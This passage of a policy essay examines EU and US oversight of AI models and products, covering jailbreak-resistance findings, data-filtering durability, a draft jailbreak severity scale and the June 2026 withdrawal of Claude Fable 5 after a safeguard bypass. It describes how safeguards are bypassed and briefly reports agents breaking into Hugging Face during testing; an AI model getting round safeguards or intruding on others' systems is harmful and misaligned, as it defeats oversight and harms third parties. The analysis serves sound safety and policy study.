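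A national authority normally oversees the small firm's tutor, even if it runs on the same model and the two products seem nearly identical to a child. The AI Office examines the model and the national authority examines the tutor, so they need to share what they learn. According to 第一财经's *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* (2026), a Chinese news report, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission by March 2026 which office would act as their contact point, though the deadline was August 2025.

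### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, order safeguards and have a model withdrawn from the market. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line with the Act.

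The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that each was titled "Simple request for information", and that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler's firm represents model providers before the authorities. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that this was the first use of the new powers and that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

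虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese commentary by Zhang Ying, reports that the August letters went to more than 30 recipients, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Commission has not published the full list. Under the Omnibus's rules on products, a company may decline to answer a "simple request", but any answer it gives must be accurate. If the August letters worked the same way, the Commission began with requests that companies could decline.

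In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, 第一财经 (Yicai) reports. According to a Euractiv headline, however, OpenAI did notify the EU under the Act. The European Commission's guidelines already counted cyberattacks connected with a model, and the theft or escape of its weights, as serious incidents. This definition is broader than New York's.

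The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints from the public, downstream firms and whistleblowers. The channel for downstream firms may be the most useful part of the enforcement system for the tutor firm, because it gives a small customer a way to put pressure on a very large supplier.

### Models that never go on sale

Zhang's commentary points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested, so it is unclear whether the model duties applied to them. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But that power is of little use if the Act doesn't apply to the model.

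The Commission's guidelines narrow the gap in the Act's coverage of unreleased models. They treat later training as part of the same model, so an unreleased version of a model already on sale should count as part of that model. Under the guidelines, the Act also covers a model used only internally if that use is essential to a product or affects people's rights. Once a developer plans to sell a model with systemic risk, the developer's duties apply from the start of pretraining.

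The remaining gap is a new model that a company pretrains from scratch and keeps for its own research. The EU's guidelines can't fully close this gap, because the exclusion is in the Act itself. New York's required reports on internal use will address this case more directly.

### Companion apps outside the high-risk list

The product rules have a different gap. Suppose the tutor firm stops selling homework help and instead sells the jealous boyfriend chatbot to adults, still on a rented model. The firm is not the model's provider, and companionship is not on the high-risk list, so its main remaining duties are to tell users that the boyfriend is an AI, which most of them presumably already know, and to mark its output as AI-generated.

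Saar raises the problem in *DEATHLY CHATBOTS UNDER THE AI ACT* when discussing Character.AI, the app at the centre of the *Garcia* case. The app's purpose was entertainment, which doesn't trigger any high-risk duties, however attached its users become.

Small design choices can change whether a product counts as high-risk. The Act treats emotion recognition as high-risk, but defines it as inferring emotions from biometric data such as facial images. An AI companion that detects sadness in a user's voice might therefore be high-risk, while one that infers it from typed messages is not, even though the messages may well reveal more.

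A product's duties can also depend on what its maker claims about health. *AI therapy under the EU AI Act*, artificialintelligenceact.eu's analysis of chatbots for therapy and emotional support, finds that such a product may be banned, high-risk or subject only to transparency duties, depending on its details. Medical-device law may apply to a chatbot sold as a treatment for depression, and that can make the product high-risk, but the law probably doesn't apply to a chatbot sold as a friend who listens.

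The Commission published its first review of the banned and high-risk lists on May 20, 2026. Smith (2026) reports in *The Commission reviewed its AI list* that the Commission discussed self-help therapy chatbots and decided to monitor them and collect more evidence, but proposed no amendment. Smith links these chatbots to documented deaths in Europe and notes that they remain outside the high-risk class.

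The model rules offer users of companion apps some indirect protection. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes large-scale harm to public health, so the developer of a leading model may have to consider whether the model fosters dependence in millions of people. But the app's maker, not the model's developer, writes the AI boyfriend's character, chooses the customers and decides how often the app messages them to ask them back. Nobody has to assess those choices before launch. If the app uses a smaller model, below the systemic-risk threshold, the model's developer doesn't have to assess systemic risk either.

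This gap looks more serious than the delay to the high-risk rules, because that delay will end on a fixed date. The gap would also be difficult to close. On its own, the Commission can add uses to the high-risk list only in areas the list already covers, such as education and employment. Companionship is not one of them, so a separate category for companion apps would probably need a vote by the European Parliament and the member states.

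## Whether restrictions survive attempts to remove them

EU law gives weight to a product's safeguards for some purposes but not others. The weight they deserve depends partly on how hard they are to remove. A restriction that anyone can undo in ten minutes leaves the product only as safe as its underlying model, while one that takes an expert several weeks to undo still stops nearly everyone else.

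The test results depend above all on whether a company hosts the model on its own computers or lets other people download it.

### Hosted models

The most useful public figures are in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that had by then studied more than 30 leading AI systems. Its testers worked with the big AI companies and posed as attackers, trying to extract answers that the companies' policies forbid. They found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested. The answers they obtained were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards, so a restriction gave hardly any protection once it was broken.

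The institute compared how much effort it took to get two leading systems, released six months apart, to comply with requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the earlier system's safeguards in ten minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The later one took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. The institute expects a novice to need far longer than an expert. It attributes the progress to extra layers of protection, such as refusal training and classifiers, and to companies' greater efforts to find and fix universal jailbreaks.

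This comparison covers one pair of systems in one of the most heavily defended subjects, so it doesn't give a general rate of improvement. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could look up still worked on some very recent systems. Even within a single model, the testers often found it much easier to get answers to forbidden requests outside biology. A classifier built to catch questions about pathogens doesn't catch questions about fraud, and subjects with many innocent uses are harder to block without turning honest users away. The testers also got some forbidden answers simply by asking. The firm with the homework tutor might therefore rent a model with strong safeguards on pathogens and weak ones on everything else a parent would worry about.

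The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) is less reassuring. It reports that skilled attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. The two results are compatible because the institute's expert spent seven hours finding a universal jailbreak, which is much harder than getting through once.

More capable models were not reliably harder to break. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a standard test of ability with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and found that ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. The institute concludes that safeguards are strong mainly where a company has spent time and money on them. A regulator can therefore use a compute threshold to identify which models to worry about, but not which of them have good safeguards.

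Developers have reported stronger results since then. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system with the lowest rate of successful attacks of any the company had tested, and no known universal jailbreak at the time. When Fable 5 returned in the summer of 2026, Anthropic wrote that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for it either, and that testers from the US Commerce Department's CAISI agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. But Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

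Hours of expert work may also become a poor measure of how well a safeguard resists attack. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced that it had automated the production of universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software can do most of the work, a safeguard that once took a day of skilled labour to break may take only some computing time. Regulators would then need to know how much labour and computing an attack takes in total, and to measure this again whenever attackers' tools improved.

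### What stronger restrictions cost honest users

A product's resistance to jailbreaks means little unless we also know how many harmless requests it blocks, because a product that refused every request would be impossible to jailbreak but useless. Anthropic says the newer version of its classifiers refuses far fewer requests than the first and adds only about 1 percent to the cost of running the model. The newer version screens every conversation with an inexpensive check of the model's internal activity and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier, which reads both the user's messages and the model's answers.

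A developer can use a better classifier to block fewer innocent requests or to widen its safety margin. For Fable 5, Anthropic widened the margin. According to a detailed list the company has since published, the model's cybersecurity classifiers should block ransomware and other plainly criminal work, as well as penetration testing, in which professionals attack a client's computers to find the weak points. They should allow secure coding and debugging. Work that helps defenders more than attackers, such as looking for flaws that other models can already find, falls between these groups. Anthropic doesn't consider this work very worrying, but it still blocks a large fraction of it to be sure of catching similar requests that are dangerous. The classifier it added after the bypass reported in June also caused more false alarms in routine programming.

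A narrow product can block a much wider range of requests than a general assistant can and still be useful. Blocking all of virology would make an assistant nearly useless to a virologist, but it would stop a tutor for 12-year-olds from answering only a few good questions. If the tutor firm adds its own strict classifier in front of its provider's, its product could be considerably harder to misuse than a general assistant on the same model. This is a good argument for judging the product separately, provided that the firm has built the classifier and someone has tested it.

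### Open-weight models

The UK AI Security Institute found that training away an open-weight model's refusals takes few resources, and that the developer can't repair weaknesses in copies people have already downloaded. In the institute's tests, safeguards on open-weight models failed much faster than those on well-defended hosted models. They failed about as quickly as those on poorly defended hosted models, although the company behind a hosted model can still improve its defences. Misuse of open-weight models is also harder to trace, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, which summarises the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues.

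In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, filtering the original training data lasted over ten times longer than safeguards added later. Rathi and Radford found that filtering outlasted a leading unlearning method by a similar margin. But filters vary in how much harmful knowledge they remove in the first place. At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*) filtered out material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This cut the model's advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge by about a third and left its useful abilities intact.

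A safeguard that lasts ten times longer than a very weak one may still not last long. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps of retraining "is not a very large amount", and that someone equipped to do a hundred steps can easily do thousands more. In a follow-up paper, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and elsewhere, estimate that reversing O'Brien's safeguard would take less than $100 of computing if the attacker already had suitable data.

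Maiwald and colleagues ran their own experiment on protein language models, which learn from proteins' amino acid sequences the way a chatbot learns from text. Biologists use these models for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually release them with open weights, and some already leave data on viruses out of the training set as a precaution. The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. They then retrained the filtered models on the missing viral proteins and measured how much computing it took to match the unfiltered ones.

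The filter made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left them about as good at the rest. Its effect also grew with model size, as Rathi and Radford had found with text. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36 percent as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting mutations in viral proteins, but 99 percent as much for other proteins.

But it was cheap to reverse. Restoring the largest model's lost performance cost between $47 and $79 in rented chips. At the same prices, the cost was about $15 for a model of 650 million parameters and roughly $1 for one of 150 million. Maiwald and colleagues think the rising cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models, but how substantial can't be determined from their data. If the cost grew only in proportion to the number of parameters, restoring a model a hundred times larger than their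 largest would cost less than $8,000, which would do little to stop a determined group. Any projection from their results is rough, because their models handle proteins rather than language and they trained each one only once.

These prices exclude the cost of finding the missing data, which may be the larger obstacle. Protein sequences are mostly public, but the collection of biology papers and test questions that O'Brien and colleagues used as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge cost its makers more than $200,000. Truly dangerous material could be harder to assemble. Maiwald and colleagues found that their models learned little about a family of viruses from data on other families, so controlling the most sensitive data might work even when controlling the model doesn't. They conclude that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself, and that governments or developers may also need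 to limit access to the models or the data.

Combining safeguards helps up to a point. O'Brien and colleagues combined filtering with a method that disrupts a model's handling of dangerous topics, and the model resisted several kinds of attack better than it did with either safeguard alone. The added method also made the model less able to use dangerous passages it was given, which filtering cannot do. But no combination they tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the relevant documents.

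Filtering does less to control behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues found that models other researchers had trained on data filtered to remove toxic text did not consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered models. Some earlier studies had found such models easier to jailbreak. O'Brien's team suspects that a model needs some understanding of cruelty to avoid being cruel, whereas it can't recite a laboratory technique it has never encountered. Filtering out a subject doesn't seem to stop a model from learning to decline questions about it. Rathi and Radford's filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered one did.

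Open-weight models also limit what restrictions on hosted models can achieve. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cybersecurity skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Even a perfect safeguard on a hosted model would keep a dangerous skill from the public only until an open-weight model acquired it. The institute still thinks this delay is valuable. It calls the period when defenders know about an ability but attackers can't yet use it cheaply an "adaptation buffer". Software companies can use those months to fix their products, and governments can use them to prepare.

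### How serious is a bypass?

If testers can eventually bypass every product's restrictions, a rule that forbids any bypass would forbid every product. Officials and companies therefore need a way to tell a trivial bypass from a dangerous one. Software engineers have long used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System to rate ordinary security flaws, but AI companies had no equivalent standard when the US government forced the withdrawal of Fable 5 over a reported bypass. Anthropic then began drafting one for AI with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

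The draft covers jailbreaks that unlock cybersecurity skills. Anthropic proposes to score each one on four criteria:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. It scores highest if it gives expert-level results or greatly speeds up experts.
- **Breadth** is how many different tasks or targets it works on. A jailbreak that exposes only a single software flaw scores zero here.
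- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could learn the technique. One that is already public gets the full score.

The scores add up to a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors can raise the level if, for example, nobody can fix the problem soon, but they can't lower it. A jailbreak that scores zero on capability gain gets level 0, however high it would otherwise score.

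Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model at that time and used it to find the flaw before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. A jailbreak that leads a model to the same flaw today is at level 0, even though the model does the same thing, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

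The scale measures what bypassing a restriction adds to what people can already do, rather than whether someone can bypass it. This is a better basis for emergency decisions, because withdrawing a product over a skill that a dozen other models offer would inconvenience its customers and barely affect attackers.

Scoring a jailbreak against what other public models can already do is a weaker basis for long-term policy, though. Each powerful model released to the public raises the baseline, so later jailbreaks that unlock the same skill score lower even though the skill is no less dangerous. If every developer measures its failures against its competitors' products, nobody is responsible for the combined risk. The companies drafting the scale also sell the models it would be applied to, so a regulator would need enough access to rival models to work out the baseline for itself.

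The scale also measures only what an attacker gains, so it can't be used to measure harm to the person in the conversation. Suppose a 12-year-old coaxes the homework tutor into acting as a jealous boyfriend. Companion apps already offer similar characters, so a scale built on the same principle would rate the capability gain as zero and the incident as informational. For a child's product, the tutor's behavior should instead be compared with what the firm promised the parents.

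### What each position can infer

The record of hosted systems gives the strongest support for overseeing the model. The UK testers broke the restrictions on all of them and reached nearly the full ability of the underlying models, so a regulator should assume that someone will eventually gain access to what the model can do. It therefore makes sense to test the model for dangerous abilities with its restrictions off, as the European Commission's position on safeguards implies. The argument is close to conclusive for open-weight models, because anyone willing to remove the restrictions can do so. The crucial decision for those models is whether to release the weights.

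People who favour overseeing the product can reply that examining the model alone would miss the difference between restrictions that take ten minutes to defeat and ones that take seven hours. That difference came from the safeguards, and it determines whether an amateur or only a skilled specialist can get through. A hosted product whose maker has made it this much harder to defeat deserves some credit, perhaps permission to serve a wider public or fewer checks on its customers. The credit should apply only to the subjects that outsiders have tested, and it should expire, because a good result against last year's attacks may mean little this year. These tests also don't show how a product treats a user who isn't trying to evade anything.

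The developer, as an organisation, must do much of the work needed to earn that credit. Anthropic doubled the number of people working on Fable 5's safeguards in the month before launch, and it plans to monitor the main jailbreak-reporting channels around the clock. A law aimed at the company can require this kind of staffing and repair, which a single inspection of a model or product would not ensure.

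A division of duties like the EU's fits these results fairly well if each company is responsible for the barriers it controls. The tutor firm probably can't afford experts to test the model developer's weapons classifiers, so the developer should have to commission those tests and share the results. The firm can test its own prompt and classifier, and it chooses which model to build on. If it runs an open-weight model on its own computers, its safeguards can still protect the children who use the tutor, but they don't stop anyone else from downloading the same model.

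## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026, after someone found a way past one of Claude Fable 5's restrictions, the US government had to decide how much weight to give the product's restrictions. The government's order led Anthropic to withdraw the product from all customers for nineteen days.

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic gave it only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies, through its Project Glasswing programme. In testing, Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an attack on a known flaw in the core of Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. Less than three months after the announcement, Anthropic was selling the public a model about as capable or somewhat better.

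### One model in two forms

On June 9 Anthropic launched that model as two products. The Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Everyone else got Fable 5, whose classifiers sent flagged requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and suspected attempts by rivals to distil the model.

Anthropic said Fable 5 performed effectively the same as Mythos 5 in the more than 95 percent of sessions without rerouting. Most customers were therefore using the full model, and the safety of selling it to them depended on what the classifiers did in the other sessions.

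Fable 5 did well in tests before launch. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for weaknesses, and they found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Fable 5 also complied with none of the harmful requests that one outside partner sent about planning attacks, writing exploits and avoiding detection, some of them using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques.

The UK AI Security Institute, however, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial testing period. This may be the most informative of the results, because it suggests that skilled people with more time could have succeeded. Anthropic had not ruled this out. It aimed to make universal jailbreaks slow and expensive enough to catch before anyone used them widely.

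### The letter of June 12

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic later confirmed that the model had identified several software flaws for them and written code showing how to exploit one. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the information to the administration.

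The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, wrote that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. Both accounts could be true if Amodei refused because he thought the evidence was weak.

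Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It barred the company from giving Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to foreign nationals anywhere without a licence, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The ban extended to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that the company may have had as little as ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening but kept its other models available.

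Lutnick named both products, although the Amazon researchers had bypassed only Fable 5's safeguards. Their finding revealed nothing new about Mythos 5, whose cybersecurity safeguards were switched off by design. Lutnick's stated concern was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn. That concern applies to the underlying model in either product, and the government did not distinguish between the two at this stage.

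It soon made one, but the less restricted product came back first:

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | On sale to everyone | Available to vetted partners |
| June 12 | Withdrawn | Withdrawn |
| June 26 | Still withdrawn | Cleared for a list of US companies and agencies |
| July 1 | Back on sale worldwide | Still limited to approved organisations |

The June 26 list had over 100 names, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Officials apparently trusted a list of known customers before they trusted Fable 5's classifiers, which makes some sense because a hundred organisations are much easier to supervise than the public. But vetting can also fail. In April, according to Tom's Hardware, unauthorised people used information from a data breach to reach the restricted Mythos model.

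Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30. According to the Atlantic Council article, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, while Mythos 5 would go only to approved US organisations. The dispute began with an order against a model, but it was resolved through a new classifier for Fable 5, limits on who could use Mythos 5 and commitments from Anthropic.

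### Two readings of the bypass

Sacks described the safeguards as the barrier between a consumer product and the full cyber abilities of Mythos. On that view, anyone who bypasses them can use Mythos, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release. Sacks wrote that a bypass allowing the "operability of a cyber weapon" could hardly be minor. His general point is sound, because when the UK AI Security Institute's testers broke other products' restrictions, they recovered nearly all of the underlying models' abilities.

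In response, Anthropic tested whether weaker models could produce what the Amazon researchers had obtained. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws, and every model tested, including the budget model Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had reached only into the classifiers' safety margin. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made much the same point in an open letter.

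On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better case about this bypass. Its claim is specific enough for others to check, and the government's own testers at CAISI thought highly of the safeguards even without the repair. The officials who spoke of a cyber weapon have published no technical evidence for that claim.

The comparison with weaker models shows the output that got past Fable 5's classifiers was harmless, but it doesn't show how much more an attacker could have extracted with the same method or a better one. This matters because the model behind the classifiers was much stronger at hacking than Haiku 4.5. The long search for a universal jailbreak is better evidence of what an attacker could have extracted. Its results were reassuring, but the search was unfinished.

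If Anthropic's comparison is right, the repair probably did little to hinder attackers. The new classifier reroutes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same flaws, so a user who tries the reported technique today may get much the same answer from the weaker model. The repair did satisfy the government, and it stopped Fable 5 from doing something Anthropic had promised it wouldn't do.

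The two sides also disagreed about the standard for withdrawing a product. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no leading developer could release a new model. That seems right, given that the UK testers found even universal jailbreaks in every system they examined. Anthropic later began drafting a severity scale to try to supply a better standard.

The government doesn't seem to have applied its standard evenly. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) says the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber abilities. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use the models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Sacks denied that the order was connected to those disputes.

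Semafor reported that the White House suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. This suspicion may have been another motive for the letter and would help explain why it covered both products. Anthropic replied that officials had not mentioned Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak.

On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published. They asked whether the worrying ability was unique to any one model, and whether the department had tested all models against the same standard. A government that wants to judge restricted products fairly would need to answer both questions.

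### Whether access to a model is an export

Lutnick used export controls, which Congress and the Commerce Department designed mainly for goods, software and technical information that cross a border. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security can privately tell a company, in an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence for a certain export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. The bureau had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but Rozenshtein writes that this was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

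Under the department's rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". So the order's legality depends partly on whether someone who types a question into Fable 5 and reads the answer has received controlled technology.

The model's weights are the easiest part to fit into these rules, because they are the technology itself. But they stay on servers in the United States and customers never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein points out that such a control might lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

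The government could instead treat the model's answers as the export. The rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, such as equipment for cyberattacks, and instructions for an attack might qualify. Under this theory, a product whose restrictions block all such answers would export nothing forbidden, so a court would have to look at how well the classifiers work. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick's letter targeted the two models and did not mention particular answers.

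That leaves access to the running model, which the order cut off. The Harvard essay calls it a considerable stretch to treat such access as a release of technology. A user sees the model's replies but never its weights, design or source code. In 2016 the bureau explained that merely potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

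The government's best answer is probably that access allows distillation. If a foreign laboratory can copy a model's abilities by asking it enough questions, access may eventually give away the technology. The essay compares this to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. An expert can, with much effort, reconstruct something like the source code from the object code, yet the rules exclude object code from deemed exports. It would be strange to treat the possibility of distillation more strictly.

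The comparison is persuasive as a reading of the current rules, but less persuasive as a guide to the danger. Anthropic says it has detected large-scale attempts at distillation, and it built a classifier to stop them. Congress could reasonably decide that access to a powerful model needs its own rule. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. This suggests that its members doubted existing law covered such use.

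Another weakness of the letter is that Lutnick cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but shut out nearly all foreign nationals, even those from allied countries. He also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology, and the House members asked whether the department had followed that law's public notice process.

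Rozenshtein considers the legal basis at least plausible on its face, while the Harvard essay calls it novel and uncertain. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23, a week before Lutnick lifted the controls.

In practice, the government could enforce this order only because Anthropic ran the model on its own computers. Reddie observes that open-weight models have so far avoided export restrictions, partly because nobody can contain a model once its developer has published it. The government can therefore shut down a model more easily when its developer keeps the weights and adds classifiers than when its developer publishes the weights, even though the restricted model is usually much harder to misuse.

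### The executive order and the secret framework

The withdrawal conflicted with a gentler policy adopted only ten days earlier. On June 2, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which directed agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic intelligence, decides which models qualify.

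The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether its model was covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The government would help choose those partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

This is oversight of the model, but triggered by ability instead of training compute, so it could apply to efficient models like the Claude models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. But the test concerns only cyber abilities, so a model dangerous only in biology would not qualify under the order's text. The order also doesn't specify whether the NSA should judge a model with its safeguards on or off. President Biden's revoked order addressed this by including models whose developers had added safeguards. Under Trump's order,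 Fable 5 and Mythos 5 might count as one covered model, or officials might treat Fable 5 as safe enough to leave out.

The answer isn't public. The agencies finished the framework by early August, but the White House decided to share the details only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported in August that the companies at a White House meeting agreed to this arrangement, and that the public doesn't know the thresholds, the models covered or the trusted partners. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unclear.

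Open-weight models are reportedly exempt. Cloud Watch, a Japanese technology news site, called this a strange place to draw the line. The exemption is hard to defend on security grounds, since the UK AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber skills. A review before release would also be more valuable for an open-weight model than for a hosted one, because the developer can't withdraw an open-weight model after releasing it.

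In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, Conner argues that the framework is voluntary in name only and connects it with what happened to OpenAI. On June 26, two weeks after the Fable 5 order, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. CNBC then reported that the administration was deciding which organisations got early access to the strongest models, a choice the developers used to make (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026)).

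Conner concludes that the president now controls the standards, the early users and the release dates, as a licensing authority would, without a law from Congress. He worries about favouritism, because nothing public would stop an administration from giving its own party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election while denying it to the other party's.

The White House rejects this description. An official told CNBC that it does not approve releases by private companies, and the executive order explicitly disclaims licensing. OpenAI could in principle have refused the request, and the delay lasted only 12 days.

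Conner's description still seems fair. Anthropic needed an actual licence, since Lutnick's letter required one. OpenAI had a strong reason to agree because a competitor had just lost its best product. But the arrangement lacks features of a proper licensing system, such as published criteria and a way to appeal. Conner accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had also called for a power to block unsafe models, with protection against political favouritism. The bills now before Congress would give such a power a legal basis.

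The Atlantic Council article proposes that the government publish its criteria and that the Commerce Department restrict a model only after CAISI has made a written finding. Before suspending public access, officials would need evidence of broad, ongoing harm. They would have to inform Congress within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless they renewed it with new evidence. The 30-day limit would not have shortened the nineteen-day shutdown, but requiring a written finding might have prevented it, because CAISI thought highly of the safeguards. However, requiring evidence of ongoing harm seems too strict for a model that could help someone make a weapon.

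The article also warns that companies may stop reporting problems to the government if reports can trigger enforcement. This is a serious risk for any system that depends on outside testing. Amazon's researchers did useful work, and as a result their company's business partner lost its main product for almost three weeks.

### What honest users lost

Anthropic wrote that it had withdrawn a model used by hundreds of millions of people. Subscribers had expected two weeks of Fable 5 at no extra cost and got about three days. When the model returned, they could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it for one more week, then had to buy credits. The Glasswing partners, whose job was to find flaws before criminals did, lost access to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks.

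The order also made no exception for narrower products built on the model. If the homework-tutor firm had rented Fable 5, its tutor would have stopped working that Friday evening, even though no child had asked it for help with attacking a computer. The firm could have switched to Opus 4.8, but it would have had to retest whether its system prompt kept the new model on schoolwork.

Since the model came back, customers who write software all day have had to put up with extra false alarms from the new classifier. The classifier was added to fix a bypass that, according to Anthropic, gave attackers nothing new.

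The restrictions on biology were Anthropic's own choice. Before launch, Anthropic tested whether its models could predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of viruses used to deliver gene therapies. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models at this task without task-specific training. Anthropic judged that its older classifiers, which blocked only a narrow set of questions about bioweapons, might no longer be enough. It chose to block almost all biology at first because building a precise classifier would have delayed the whole product by weeks or months.

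Anthropic narrowed the block in August. Its staff rewrote the rules the classifier learns from to describe harmless uses in detail, and consulted experts inside and outside the company before retraining the classifier. Flagged requests now go to a newer model, Claude Opus 5. Anthropic has since introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program for professional biologists, whom the public version still doesn't serve. The program gives them access to several Claude models, including Mythos, with looser safeguards for biology.

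The August update let the public get more help with biology from Fable 5 without the release of a new model. A government review held only before a model's release would miss such a change. In June Anthropic promised to let officials test its most advanced models and their safeguards before a broad release, and to share any safeguards it builds in response to a significant jailbreak. In its published promises, Anthropic doesn't mention safeguards that it later relaxes.

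## What companion apps show about where harm comes from

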